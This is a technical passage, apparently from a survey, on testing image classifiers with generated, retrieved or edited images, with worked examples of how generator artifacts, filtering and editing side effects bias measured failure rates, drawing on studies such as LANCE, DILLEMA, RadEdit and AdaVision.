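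Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of a dataset's photographs, 74% of the images generated from a plain prompt, and 62% of those generated from the same prompt with "in the snow" added. Comparing the snow images with the photographs would attribute an 18-point drop to snow. Comparing them with the plain-prompt images attributes only 12 points to snow, and the other six to the switch from photographs to generated images. With 500 images in each generated set, chance could move the 12-point estimate by about six points in either direction.

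To see what the subtraction assumes, write R₀ and R₁ for accuracy on photographs without and with the change, and G₀ and G₁ for accuracy on generated images. The costs of being generated are c₀ = R₀ − G₀ and c₁ = R₁ − G₁. Then

G₁ − G₀ = (R₁ − R₀) − (c₁ − c₀).

The left side is the tester's estimate, and R₁ − R₀ is the effect on photographs. They are equal only if using generated images instead of photographs lowers the model's performance by the same amount with and without the change.

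In the example, c₀ is six points. If c₁ is also six, accuracy on snowy photographs would be 68%, and the estimate of −12 would be right. The word "snow" might instead lead the generator to produce images that look like Christmas cards. If that raises c₁ to 13 points, accuracy on the generated snow images falls to 55% and the estimate becomes −19, although the effect of real snow is still −12. The bias can also go the other way if snow covers cluttered backgrounds that the generator draws badly. In that case c₁ might be zero, and the estimate would be only −6.

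Depiction errors cause the same problem when the change makes the object harder to draw, because the extra misdrawn images lower measured accuracy even if the classifier is no worse at recognising the object. Filtering can remove some misdrawn images, but it also makes the two sets less comparable. When the change was an added person, 29.9% of images passed the filter, compared with 92.6% without the change, and the benchmark compares only the images that passed.

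Subtraction is also unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The classifier did badly on the plates Stable Diffusion generated from the class name, whatever change the researchers requested. If it had scored 5% on the plain plates, subtracting its 2% score on plates in grass would give a drop of three points, compared with the 15 found with the learned word. At the high end, classifiers failed much less often on Imagen's plain pictures than on ImageNet's photographs, so a change could make images considerably harder and still cause few errors.

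The estimate also depends on the classifier. Vendrow and colleagues found that placing objects in water and using studio lighting reduced average accuracy by similar amounts, but better accuracy on the plain images led to a larger advantage in water than under studio lighting. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to apply changes such as snow in gradual steps, fitted lines relating accuracy on plain images to accuracy on changed images across 16 classifiers, with slopes from 0.5 to 2.5. At a slope of 2.5, a classifier that is ten points better on plain images is 25 points better on the changed ones, so the average drop describes neither strong nor weak classifiers well.

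One result in *CNS-Bench* supports using differences. Starting accuracy was higher on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes than on all 1,000, but the drops for snow and cartoon style were about the same. Both sets were generated, however, so this doesn't show that the accuracy lost by using generated images cancels out. To check that, a tester needs some photographs with the change, which give a direct estimate of c₁.

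### Classifiers that recognise generated images

Images from even the best generators differ from photographs by a large, measurable amount. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained three kinds of network to tell real images from generated ones and tested them on new images. For ImageNet, it used 100,000 training images and 50,000 test images from each source. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 generators were trained on those same datasets, so their images should drift less than those from a general text-to-image model.

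| Images to tell apart | FID of each generator | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets from the same U-ViT generator | – | 50.8% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and EDM | 1.79 | 96.3% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet and U-ViT-H/2 | 2.29 | 99.95% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet and EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 | 2.29 and 2.27 | 99.7% | 86.1% | 97.6% |
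| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 2.91 and 1.81 | 74.9% | 59.6% | 57.4% |

Chance is 50%, and the control in the top row shows that the networks detect no difference when there is none. In a harder task, a ResNet-50 classified images as COCO photographs or the output of one of three text-to-image models. Its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Clues that an image was generated were spread throughout it. A 16 by 16 pixel patch from the centre was enough to tell ImageNet images from U-ViT-H/2 images with 99.8% accuracy. Detection became difficult only when You and colleagues removed everything except the coarsest patterns of light and dark. JPEG compression could explain part of this, since it leaves fine traces throughout a picture, and web photographs are usually JPEG files while newly generated images usually aren't. The result also depends on the detector, as networks not pretrained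 on ImageNet reached only 53% to 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, provide evidence that the drift goes beyond fine traces. They compared ImageNet photographs with images from Midjourney, Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and trained a new detector each time they removed more detail. The detectors were still right 78% to 91% of the time on images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They were right 59% to 69% of the time on images reduced to a single pixel, so even average colour and brightness differed between the sets.

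### What FID cannot show

FID doesn't detect most of this. In the table, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have nearly the same FID, but the networks separate them easily. EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, a small and a large version of one generator, have clearly different FIDs, but the networks separate them much less accurately. The ResNet-50's 75% accuracy on that pair is still well above chance.

Human judgements also differed from the networks'. You et al. asked 19 graduate students with machine-learning experience to judge 32 pairs of images in each of three tasks. The students were far worse than the networks at picking the real image, and close to guessing when they had to tell U-ViT-H/2 from DiT-XL/2. They did about as well as the networks when they had to choose the better-looking picture from two versions of EDM2. The networks may be detecting a generator's design more than its quality.

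FID misses so much because it compares only the means and covariances of image features. For a single feature, the formula becomes

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Imagine a feature that measures how much food is on a plate. One set has only full plates (+1) and empty plates (−1) in equal numbers, while the other follows a bell curve around half-full plates (0) with a standard deviation of 1. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their FID is zero, but a classifier that fails on empty plates would do much worse on the first set.

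FID is also poor at detecting a problem in a single class. If the features of plates shift by δ and the other 999 ImageNet classes stay the same, the overall mean moves by δ/1,000, which adds only δ²/1,000,000 to the first term of the formula. Stable Diffusion could therefore generate only empty plates with little effect on the score.

There is also no fixed FID at which two sets count as equivalent. Rafi and colleagues point out that the FID between two random halves of one dataset differs from dataset to dataset, even though the halves come from the same distribution by definition. According to You and colleagues, the best generators now score close to ImageNet's own validation photographs, but networks can still distinguish the generated images from real ones.

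### Why a detectable difference may not matter

A difference that a detector can find may not affect the model under test. If a generator marked one corner pixel in every image, a detector could identify every generated image without error while an object classifier gave the same answers as before.

The relation can be made exact with the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible detector is right with probability

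½ + ½·TV.

The images that a classifier labels correctly are one such set, so if the labels are right, its accuracies on the two distributions can differ by at most TV. A TV near zero would guarantee similar accuracy. The detector for U-ViT-H/2 was right 99.95% of the time, which implies a TV of about 0.999. With a TV that high, the classifier's accuracy could be the same on both distributions or differ by almost any amount.

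Real classifiers can come close to both extremes. *GenSyn10* (2026) contains 60,000 images by three generators in CIFAR-10's ten classes, and classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's photographs labelled up to 96.86% of them correctly. The drift caused few errors for the best classifier, at least in images only 32 pixels wide, a size that hides many artifacts.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately built a classifier that succeeds on generated images and fails on photographs. They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and had four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, produce images from the captions. A detector separated the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed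 labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs, so a tester with only generated images would have thought it was excellent.

Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. But they also prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can behave this way however small the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, as long as the distributions don't overlap. FID is a squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves fitted to image features, so a low FID doesn't rule out this behavior either.

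### Do generated test sets rank models correctly?

A generated test set could give the wrong failure rates and still rank models in the right order. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats the right order as the minimum requirement and uses three measures of agreement between synthetic and real scores. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, Spearman's ρ compares only the models' ranks, and the mean absolute error is the average gap between the scores. If every model scores exactly ten points too high on generated images, r and ρ are both 1 and the mean absolute error is ten points.

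In the most direct recent test, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of 14 types on generated images alone, then measured each network's error on new generated images and on photographs. The two error rates were strongly correlated for each generator, with an r² of up to 0.92 (r of about 0.96) for Qwen-Image. The networks ranged from plain convolutional designs to ResNets, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation would probably be weaker among a few top models with similar scores.

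The correlation can also be negative. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested their thirteen ResNet-50s, each trained on images from a different generator, on photographs and on new images from the same generator. The classifier trained on Qwen's images scored 97.9% on new Qwen images and 9.9% on photographs, while the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's images scored 79.6% on new images from that generator and 45.5% on photographs. Across all thirteen, Spearman's ρ was about −0.77, so classifiers that scored higher on generated images generally scored lower on photographs.

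The two results are compatible. Odunlami and colleagues varied the network and kept the generator fixed for each correlation, while Adamkiewicz and colleagues varied the generator and used a separate test set for each classifier. Generators that draw narrow, easily separated classes produce both an easy test and poor training data. A ranking is therefore hard to trust if only some of the models were trained on the test generator's images.

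There is less evidence for models trained mainly on photographs, the usual targets of a search for failures. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares how models and people describe street scenes in 50 synthetic images and 50 photographs. All the models agreed less with people on the synthetic images, but their ranking by agreement stayed the same. The two sets show different scenes, so the lower agreement may be due to the scenes rather than to the images being synthetic.

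Corruptions such as noise and blur can be added to images without a generator, so they offer a comparison. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' accuracy on artificially corrupted images and on photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels, so the artificial scores account for roughly half to three quarters of the variation in the real ones. These corruptions keep the original object in the picture, whereas a generator can also misdraw the object or remove the food from the plate, so its test images can differ from photographs in more ways.

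## Retrieving or editing real photographs instead of generating them

When a generator draws a whole test image, any part of it can be wrong or unusual. A tester can rely less on the generator by searching for existing photographs of the scene, or by having the generator change only one element of a real photograph.

### Searching five billion web images

Gao's AdaVision retrieves existing images and lets a user steer the search towards a model's failures. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP turns the text into a vector, and AdaVision fetches the images in LAION-5B whose vectors are closest to it. The model under test gives an answer for each image, and the user marks the answer as a pass or a fail, or marks the image as off-topic. AdaVision then combines the vectors of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, blends the result with the topic's vector and searches again,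 so later rounds return more images like those the model got wrong. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics.

The user compares the model's answer with the image itself, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a prompt. But the search selects for failures, so the failure rate among the images users see during it would be inflated. Gao therefore measured failure rates on new images. For each of six ImageNet classes, including banana, broom and candle, Gao took the five topics in which users had found the most failures. Gao then ran a new LAION-5B search for each topic's name, excluded images that users had already seen, and kept the first 50 results that fitted the topic. An answer counted as a failure if the model missed the object and named something that was not in the picture.

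| Images | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, "a photo of" the class | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet's validation photographs | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino topics, two versions | 8.6% and 7.33% | 20.44% and 25.45% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.47% | 56.93% |

Domino automatically groups a model's errors and writes a caption for each group. Many of its captions made no sense ("a photo of skiing at sandal"), and the table omits those.

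The large Vision Transformer ViT-H/14 failed on 28.47% of 1,500 human-checked images, or about 427. Its failures recurred on photographs from a second source. It misclassified 23.3% of images when tested on 50 Google Images results per topic, compared with 27.4% of held-out LAION-5B images. By contrast, 30 of the 36 confusions that Wiles and colleagues found using Imagen never appeared in their web photographs.

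Gao describes these failure rates as orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. That is true of the rates Wiles and colleagues report for one particular wrong answer, such as "bee". If any failure counts, the ResNet-50 failed on 4% to 6% of their images of flies on flowers and crayfish in nets, so AdaVision's 57% is roughly ten times as high. The two studies also used different classes and failure tests.

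Fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the AdaVision topics raised its accuracy on new images from those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary images of the same six classes raised it to 82.5%, about half the gain. Some of the failures may therefore have had less to do with the specific scene in the topic than with how web images of bananas or brooms differ from ImageNet's.

### Off-topic results and missing scenes

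Retrieval avoids depiction errors but can return off-topic images, a risk that also applied to the web photographs in the Imagen study. Gao notes that CLIP's results get worse as a topic becomes more complex, especially if it involves several relations in which the order matters (a cup on a book is different from a book on a cup). In AdaVision, off-topic images take up the user's time but do not create false failures, because the user discards them.

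A search also cannot return a picture that nobody has taken. Gao warns that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images, and even photographs of everyday scenes can be too scarce to reveal a rare failure. If a model fails on 0.72% of such photographs, the failure rate found with Imagen's images of flies on flowers, a tester who looks at 50 has a 70% chance of seeing no failure.

Retrieval can still cause drift, because the images closest to a topic's name are not a random sample of the photographs that fit it and may be unusually typical. ViT-H/14 had a far lower failure rate on the plain LAION-5B results than on ImageNet's photographs, just as the ResNet-50 did better on Imagen's plain pictures. Scoring explains part of the difference, since ImageNet accepts only one label even for pictures with several objects. Still, a low failure rate on the top search results is weak evidence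 that a model handles a class well.

### Changing one element of a photograph

Even if nobody has photographed a scene, there may be a photograph that differs from it in only one respect. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) starts with a photograph, such as one of huskies pulling a dog sled, edits the dogs into another breed, and tests whether a classifier still recognises the sled.

The pipeline has four steps. First, the captioning model BLIP-2 describes the photograph. Second, a language model changes one element of the caption, which can be the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the kind of image (for example, "photo" becomes "painting"). Third, Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. It finds starting noise and settings from which it can reproduce the original, then generates the picture again with the new caption. While doing so, it reuses part of its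 record of which image regions relate to each other and to each word, which helps preserve the layout. Finally, the model under test labels both the original and the edited image.

Each edit has to pass two kinds of filter. A text filter removes caption changes that are too close in meaning to the intended label, since these might replace the labelled object. An image filter then measures whether the picture changed in the same direction as the caption:

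S = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

ΔI is the change in CLIP's vector for the image, and ΔT is the change in its vector for the caption. S is close to 1 if the two changes point the same way, and the pipeline discards images with a low S. The edited image must also match the new caption better than the old one.

From 750 photographs in 15 ImageNet classes, this produced 781 edited images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

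| Model | Original | Reconstructed, no edit | One random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |

When Stable Diffusion reconstructed each photograph without editing it, accuracy hardly changed. This control suggests that passing a picture through the generator does not by itself explain the drops, but it does not cover the editing step. The FID from the originals is 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edited images, and that gap includes both the changes Prabhu and colleagues intended and any they did not.

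### How much of the drop lost labels could explain

In the human study, 15 people rated 50 randomly chosen edits, ten of each type. On scales from 1 to 5, the edits averaged 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for whether the edit had worked, and 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to it. The raters found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. That figure covers all edited images that passed the filters, and Prabhu and colleagues don't report it separately for the images that the models got wrong.

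The remaining 5% matters because the accuracy drops are small. Suppose the labels no longer fit 5% of the images, and a model that was right about these images as often as the others is now marked correct on only 10% of them. This would account for 0.05 × (80 − 10), or 3.5 points, of the ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop. It would account for 3.8 of ConvNeXt's 4.2 points, but only 2.3 of CLIP's 8.0. A sample of 50 images is too small to estimate the share of wrong labels precisely, but under these assumptions ConvNeXt may have had little real difficulty with the edits.

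The mix of classes also changed. The original set has 50 photographs per class, while the edited set has 125 images of swimming caps and 14 of keyboard space bars. Prabhu and colleagues subtract the average accuracy on one set from that on the other, so a different balance of easy and hard classes could change the result even if no edit changed a model's answer. Comparing each edited image with its own original would avoid this.

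### What pairing cancels

For one photograph, let f(t, s) be the model's confidence in the intended label, where t is 1 if the picture contains the requested change and s is 1 if it contains the editor's side effects. The tester wants to know f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), but the pair of images gives

f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + [f(1, 1) − f(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the requested change, and the second is the effect of everything else the editor altered. Pairing holds fixed whatever the two pictures share, such as the camera angle, the pose or an object half out of view. This is an advantage over the method of Vendrow and colleagues, who compared averages over different generated pictures. But pairing does not change the second bracket, and using more photographs does not remove it if the editor tends to make the same unwanted change each time.

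In Prabhu and colleagues' example for the class "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption made Stable Diffusion change her clothes too, probably to match what middle-aged women wear in its training images. They acknowledge that the result "cannot strictly be considered a counterfactual". Suppose the classifier's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but would have fallen only to 0.7 if the clothes had stayed the same. A tester would attribute the whole drop of 0.4 to the woman's age, although age accounts for 0.1 and the new clothes for 0.3.

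The filters are unlikely to catch this. An older woman in a longer skirt fits the new caption at least as well as one in a miniskirt, so CLIP may give the picture a high S. The caption change does not mention the skirt, so the text filter has no grounds to reject it. For a similar reason, that filter accepted changing a typewriter to a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", although staplers have no space bar.

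Prabhu and colleagues rank individual edits by the absolute change in confidence. Moving passengers in seat belts from a car to a bus changed the ResNet-50's confidence in "seat belt" by 31 points on average, which they interpret as sensitivity to a barely visible difference between the vehicles. An absolute change cannot be negative, so side effects of the editing will add to the average even if they raise confidence as often as they lower it. A tester could estimate how much they add by making edits of similar size that should not matter, such as changing the colour of the passenger's shirt.

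### Why DILLEMA's 99.7% and the rates for mined failures differ

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also combines a captioning model, a language model and a generator, but keeps less of the photograph. The language model lists what can change without affecting the label and writes a new caption. ControlNet, an extension of Stable Diffusion that accepts a guiding sketch as well as text, then generates an image from the new caption and the outlines of the original photograph. The researchers made five versions each of 25 photographs from every one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 125,000 test images.

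To check the labels, they asked five Mechanical Turk workers about each image in a sample and accepted an answer if at least four agreed. In a random sample of 300 edited ImageNet images, 299 kept their label, which is 99.7%. In a separate sample of 100 edited images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, 82.7% were valid. (With exactly 100 images that percentage is impossible, so a few must have dropped out.)

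| Images that people judged | Number | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| DILLEMA, random edited images | 300 | 99.7% |
| LANCE, random edited images | 50 | 95% |
| DILLEMA, misclassified by ResNet-18 | about 100 | 82.7% |
| Latent-space search, ImageNet classes | 160 | 68% |
| Latent-space search, all tasks | 429 | 38% |

The last two rows are failures that Maryam and colleagues mined with Stable Diffusion and the larger step. DILLEMA's 99.7% describes edited images in general, not only those that a classifier got wrong, so these rows do not contradict it. DILLEMA's comparable figure is 82.7%, which may be higher than the others because DILLEMA makes a fixed number of edits and does not push any of them towards an error.

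Selection cannot explain the gap between DILLEMA's two figures, though. The ResNet-18 misclassified 53.29% of the edited images. If 17.3% of those misclassified images no longer matched their labels, they would make up 9.2% of all edited images, and the random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 of them, but the workers found only one. If only 0.3% of all edited images no longer matched their labels, the share among the misclassified ones could be at most 0.6%.

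The workers must have judged the two samples differently, or the samples must have come from different pools. Baresi and colleagues mention two types of question, and the one about misclassified images may have been stricter. The labels may also have been broader than ImageNet's. In their example of the method, ControlNet recolours a yellow bird blue and red, and they treat the label "bird" as preserved. ImageNet has no "bird" class, but it does have goldfinches and indigo buntings, which differ mainly in colour. A worker who still sees a bird would approve a blue goldfinch, even though a classifier could reasonably label it "indigo bunting".

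On average, the three ResNets that Baresi and colleagues tested misclassified 47.0% of the edited images and 3.1% of the originals, a ratio of about 15 to 1. The researchers themselves corrected the 47.0% to 38.9% by multiplying it by 82.7%. The 3.1% is harder to accept, because their ResNet-50 misclassified only 2.55% of the original photographs, while the ResNet-50 in Guo's study misclassified 23.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs. Baresi and colleagues must have used easier photographs or counted errors more leniently. Their ResNet-50 misclassified 45.47% of the edited images, which is about twice the error rate in Guo's study.

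The classifier got all five versions wrong for 33% of the source photographs, compared with the 2% to 4% expected if errors were independent. The five versions must therefore share a cause of error, such as an object that is hard to recognise from its outlines or a class that depends on colour. Baresi and colleagues concede that a model may do worse because the pictures look synthetic, but answer that people could still recognise the labels. This is evidence against depiction errors, but it doesn't rule out the synthetic look as a cause, because people can recognise an object in a picture that looks nothing like the classifier's training photographs. Redrawing each photograph from its unchanged caption, as in LANCE's control, would have shown how many errors came from the redrawing.

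DILLEMA also tests a model on edited versions of simulated street scenes, where the model assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. Workers agreed that the pedestrians were still there in 11 of 13 edited images. The model's accuracy on pedestrians fell from 72% to 38%. If the edits had removed 15% of the pedestrians, that would account for about 11 points of the 34-point fall. Among the categories the paper singles out, accuracy fell most for pavements, from 97% to 38%, but the workers did not check the pavements.

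### Erasing a disease along with its treatment

Side effects can also make a faulty model look sound. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows this with chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. In one X-ray collection, CANDID-PTX, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier trained on it to find pneumothorax can score well by detecting drains alone.

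A tester could expose this by erasing the pneumothorax and leaving the drain, so that the correct answer becomes "no pneumothorax". When Pérez-García and colleagues tried this with LANCE's editing method, the drain disappeared too. A classifier that only detects drains would then answer "no pneumothorax" and pass the test. Because the edit removed the feature that should have misled the classifier, the two brackets in the notation above cancel out, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it classifies the lungs correctly.

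Something similar happened with COVID-19 images. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so a classifier could tell them apart by the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Erasing the signs of disease with LANCE's method also erased or altered those letters.

In a third test, the side effect created false failures. The model under test outlines the lungs, and the tester adds fluid to a healthy lung and keeps the original outline as the correct answer. This works only if the edit leaves the edge of the lung where it was. To compare outlines, the researchers used the Dice score,

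Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A and B are the areas inside the two outlines. Multiplied by 100, it runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for identical areas. A model trained on varied patients scored 95.5 on the original X-rays. After edits with LANCE's method it scored 78.9 or 80.1, depending on how the editor converted the image to noise. After edits that protected the lung's edge it scored 93.9. Most of the apparent failure therefore came from lungs whose borders had moved.

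Pérez-García and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand and used a generator trained on X-rays, so they tested LANCE's editing method rather than its whole pipeline. They show examples of missing drains but don't count how often drains go missing. In another example, the edit left most of the drain and redrew the pneumothorax to look like a wire.

### Masks for what must change and what must stay

Their remedy is to give the editor two masks, which mark regions of the image. The edit mask covers what should change, here the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers what must stay, here the drain. RadEdit first stores noisier and noisier versions of the original X-ray. It then removes the noise step by step and lets the prompt steer the picture strongly, but only inside the edit mask. After every step it restores the protected region:

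x ← m·x̂ + (1 − m)·x

Here x is the picture in progress, x̂ is the stored version of the original at the same noise level, and m is 1 inside the keep mask and 0 elsewhere. Areas in neither mask can adjust slightly without following the prompt. This prevents the kind of visible seam that DiffEdit leaves, an earlier method that changes nothing outside a single mask.

The researchers then tested two classifiers for each disease. They expected the first to rely on the misleading feature and trained the second on data meant to prevent this. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

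| Disease | Classifier | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19 | positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax | also trained to locate pneumothorax and drains | 93.7 | 81.7 |

Pérez-García and colleagues use the second classifier as a control, since bad edits should have lowered its accuracy too. If it would detect 90% of any pneumothoraces left behind, at most roughly 20% of the edited images still contain one, and at most about a quarter of the first classifier's apparent errors are actually correct answers. The similar scores of 74.4% and 76.0% for COVID-19 are less informative, because the correct answer for every edited image is "negative", and a classifier biased towards that answer would score well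 however poor the edits were.

Real X-rays provide better support for RadEdit's findings. Earlier studies, whose designs RadEdit followed, had already found that classifiers mistake drains for pneumothorax and rely on an image's source to detect COVID-19. RadEdit therefore reproduced two known failures, using many more images than were available before. CANDID-PTX's test set contains only 16 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with more than 600 edited ones.

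### What masks leave uncontrolled

A keep mask protects only what someone has marked. If pneumothorax patients tend to have another feature that nobody has noticed, the edit can remove it along with the disease. Drawing masks automatically does not solve the problem. DiffEdit's predicted masks for the pneumothorax had a Dice score of only 18.4 against hand-drawn ones, and they often included the drain. Masks also cannot separate overlapping features, and RadEdit assumes that misleading features mostly lie outside the area being edited.

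Pérez-García and colleagues say that unwanted changes can never be ruled out completely, and that a poor edit can itself cause a drop in performance. They filter edits with the same direction score as LANCE, using a model trained on X-rays and their reports. They warn that this model may be biased too, and that the score is not suited to detecting the artifacts that LANCE and DiffEdit produced.

*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measures the side effects directly. It uses a diffusion model to add increasing amounts of fluid around the lungs and a classifier to score 14 other findings from 0 to 1. The median change in these scores was 0.46 without a constraint and 0.20 with one, and the fluid increased almost as steadily with the constraint as without it. The findings most strongly associated with fluid tended to change the most, which is consistent with the drain example. But the same classifier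 both steered the edits and measured the changes, so 0.20 may understate the side effects.

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) counts an edit as valid only if the requested change is there, nothing else has changed and the image quality is acceptable. Afaq and Raza's editor restores the original pixels everywhere outside a learned mask, though they note that this "does not guarantee that the chosen region is correct". By this standard, 93.5% of 2,400 edits were valid. Two readers approved 93.3% of a sample of 240 without knowing which method had made each image.

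Those rates again cover all edits, and the valid share would probably be lower among the images that a good classifier got wrong.

Editing only one class of images can add a confound. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes a stress test of a pneumonia detector in which Google's general-purpose image editor, Nano Banana, added a small calcified nodule to the normal X-rays. The pneumonia images were left unedited. Any trace the editor leaves is therefore present in only one class, and the detector could respond to that trace instead of the nodule. Passing the pneumonia images through the editor as well, with an instruction to change nothing, would help separate the effect of the trace from that of the nodule.

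## Generator errors in viewpoint, colour and setting, and 3D rendering as an alternative

Editing a photograph preserves some of the real camera angle and light. A tester who generates the whole image from text has to rely on the generator for these too, and checking that the image shows the labelled object doesn't verify them. If the prompt asks for a dog seen from behind and the generator draws one from the side, a classifier that misses the dog is still wrong, but the tester will attribute the error to the rear view.

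### How a missed attribute shifts the blame

Suppose a share q of the images generated for a rear view really show one, and the rest show an ordinary side view. If the classifier's accuracy is a₁ on rear views and a₀ on side views, the tester measures

q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀.

A generator that ignores an attribute in some images makes the classifier's weakness on that attribute look smaller. For the rear view, the measured drop in accuracy is q·(a₀ − a₁), while the real drop is a₀ − a₁. With a₁ = 75%, a₀ = 95% and q = 60%, the measured accuracy is 83%, so the measured drop is 12 points instead of 20.

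The opposite error occurs when the generator adds something harder than the prompt requested, as in the earlier example of snow scenes that look like Christmas cards. The tester then blames the requested attribute for the extra difficulty.

### 1,032 kinds of dog picture

Le Coz and colleagues observed both kinds of error, with some dogs drawn from the wrong side and others drawn as cartoons. They tested a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, adding up its probabilities for 119 dog breeds to get a single probability for "dog". This dog detector is right on more than 99% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

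To find conditions in which it does worse, they combined four kinds of weather, seven locations, day or night, eight colours and three viewpoints. Removing impossible combinations, such as sun at night, left 1,032 of the 1,344. They used each remaining combination to fill the blanks in a fixed sentence, and gave that sentence to Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the prompt.

CLIP then compared every image with all 1,032 prompts, and the program kept an image only if its own prompt matched it best. Collecting 50 images per combination took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, and some combinations needed hundreds of attempts. When a combination needed 200 attempts, the 50 images kept were a quarter of those generated and may not be typical of the rest.

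To find the worst combinations without generating them all, the program starts with ten random combinations and fits a linear model that predicts accuracy from the attributes. It then picks the untested combination whose accuracy is expected to fall furthest below the lowest found so far, generates and classifies its images, and refits the model. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods for when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The program found all of the 103 least accurate combinations after testing about 40% of the total. Combinatorial testing, an older method designed to cover the attributes evenly, did little better than picking at random.

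The classifier recognised 98% of white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, 86% when the beach was rainy, and 66% of blue dogs seen from behind in foggy mountains at night. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the attributes explain the classifier's failures, since a model given only the attributes can predict the accuracy. But the attributes would predict accuracy just as well if they determined how badly the generator drew the dog.

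The rainy beach example shows how hard it is to tell generator errors from classifier failures. Le Coz and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion tends to add an umbrella when it rains and sunglasses at the beach. The classifier divides its confidence among 1,000 classes, so a large umbrella can reduce its confidence in the dog breeds even when the dog is clearly visible. Umbrellas could therefore explain part of the 12-point difference between sun and rain.

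They also report that the viewpoint was sometimes wrong, and that a few combinations failed altogether. When the prompt asked for a green dog, seen from the front, in the mountains on a rainy night, nearly all the images came out as cartoons. Replacing "raining" with "snowing" made the cartoons disappear. The filter was not set up to reject them, because none of the 1,032 prompts mentions a style and a cartoon can match its own prompt better than any other prompt. The researchers ask whether this counts as a generator failure, and suggest adding "a realistic image" to the prompt. The cartoons presumably still show dogs, but a vision model's failure on them is not evidence that it has trouble with rain.

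Some of the colours are also ambiguous. Dog breeders use "red" for a reddish brown coat and "blue" for a grey one, so the generator can follow the prompt by drawing either a dog with a natural coat or one that is literally red or blue.

### Why a search for low accuracy finds the generator's weak spots

The search in latent space described earlier could favour distorted images because it used only the classifier's confidence. A search over attributes can favour whole groups of images in the same way. For each combination of attributes, the program receives only the share of images the classifier got wrong, which is g·h + (1 − g)·e in the earlier notation. It selects the combinations where this share is highest, whether g or e is responsible.

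In an invented set of 1,000 combinations, the classifier misses 5% of the dogs on 850. On another 100 it has a real weakness and misses 15%. On the last 50 it has no particular weakness, but the generator spoils 30% of the images. The classifier misses 90% of the spoiled images and the usual 5% of the rest, so its measured error rate there is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 30.5%. A search for the 50 worst combinations would therefore return only generator faults, even though real weaknesses are twice as common, and a more efficient search would only find the same faults sooner.

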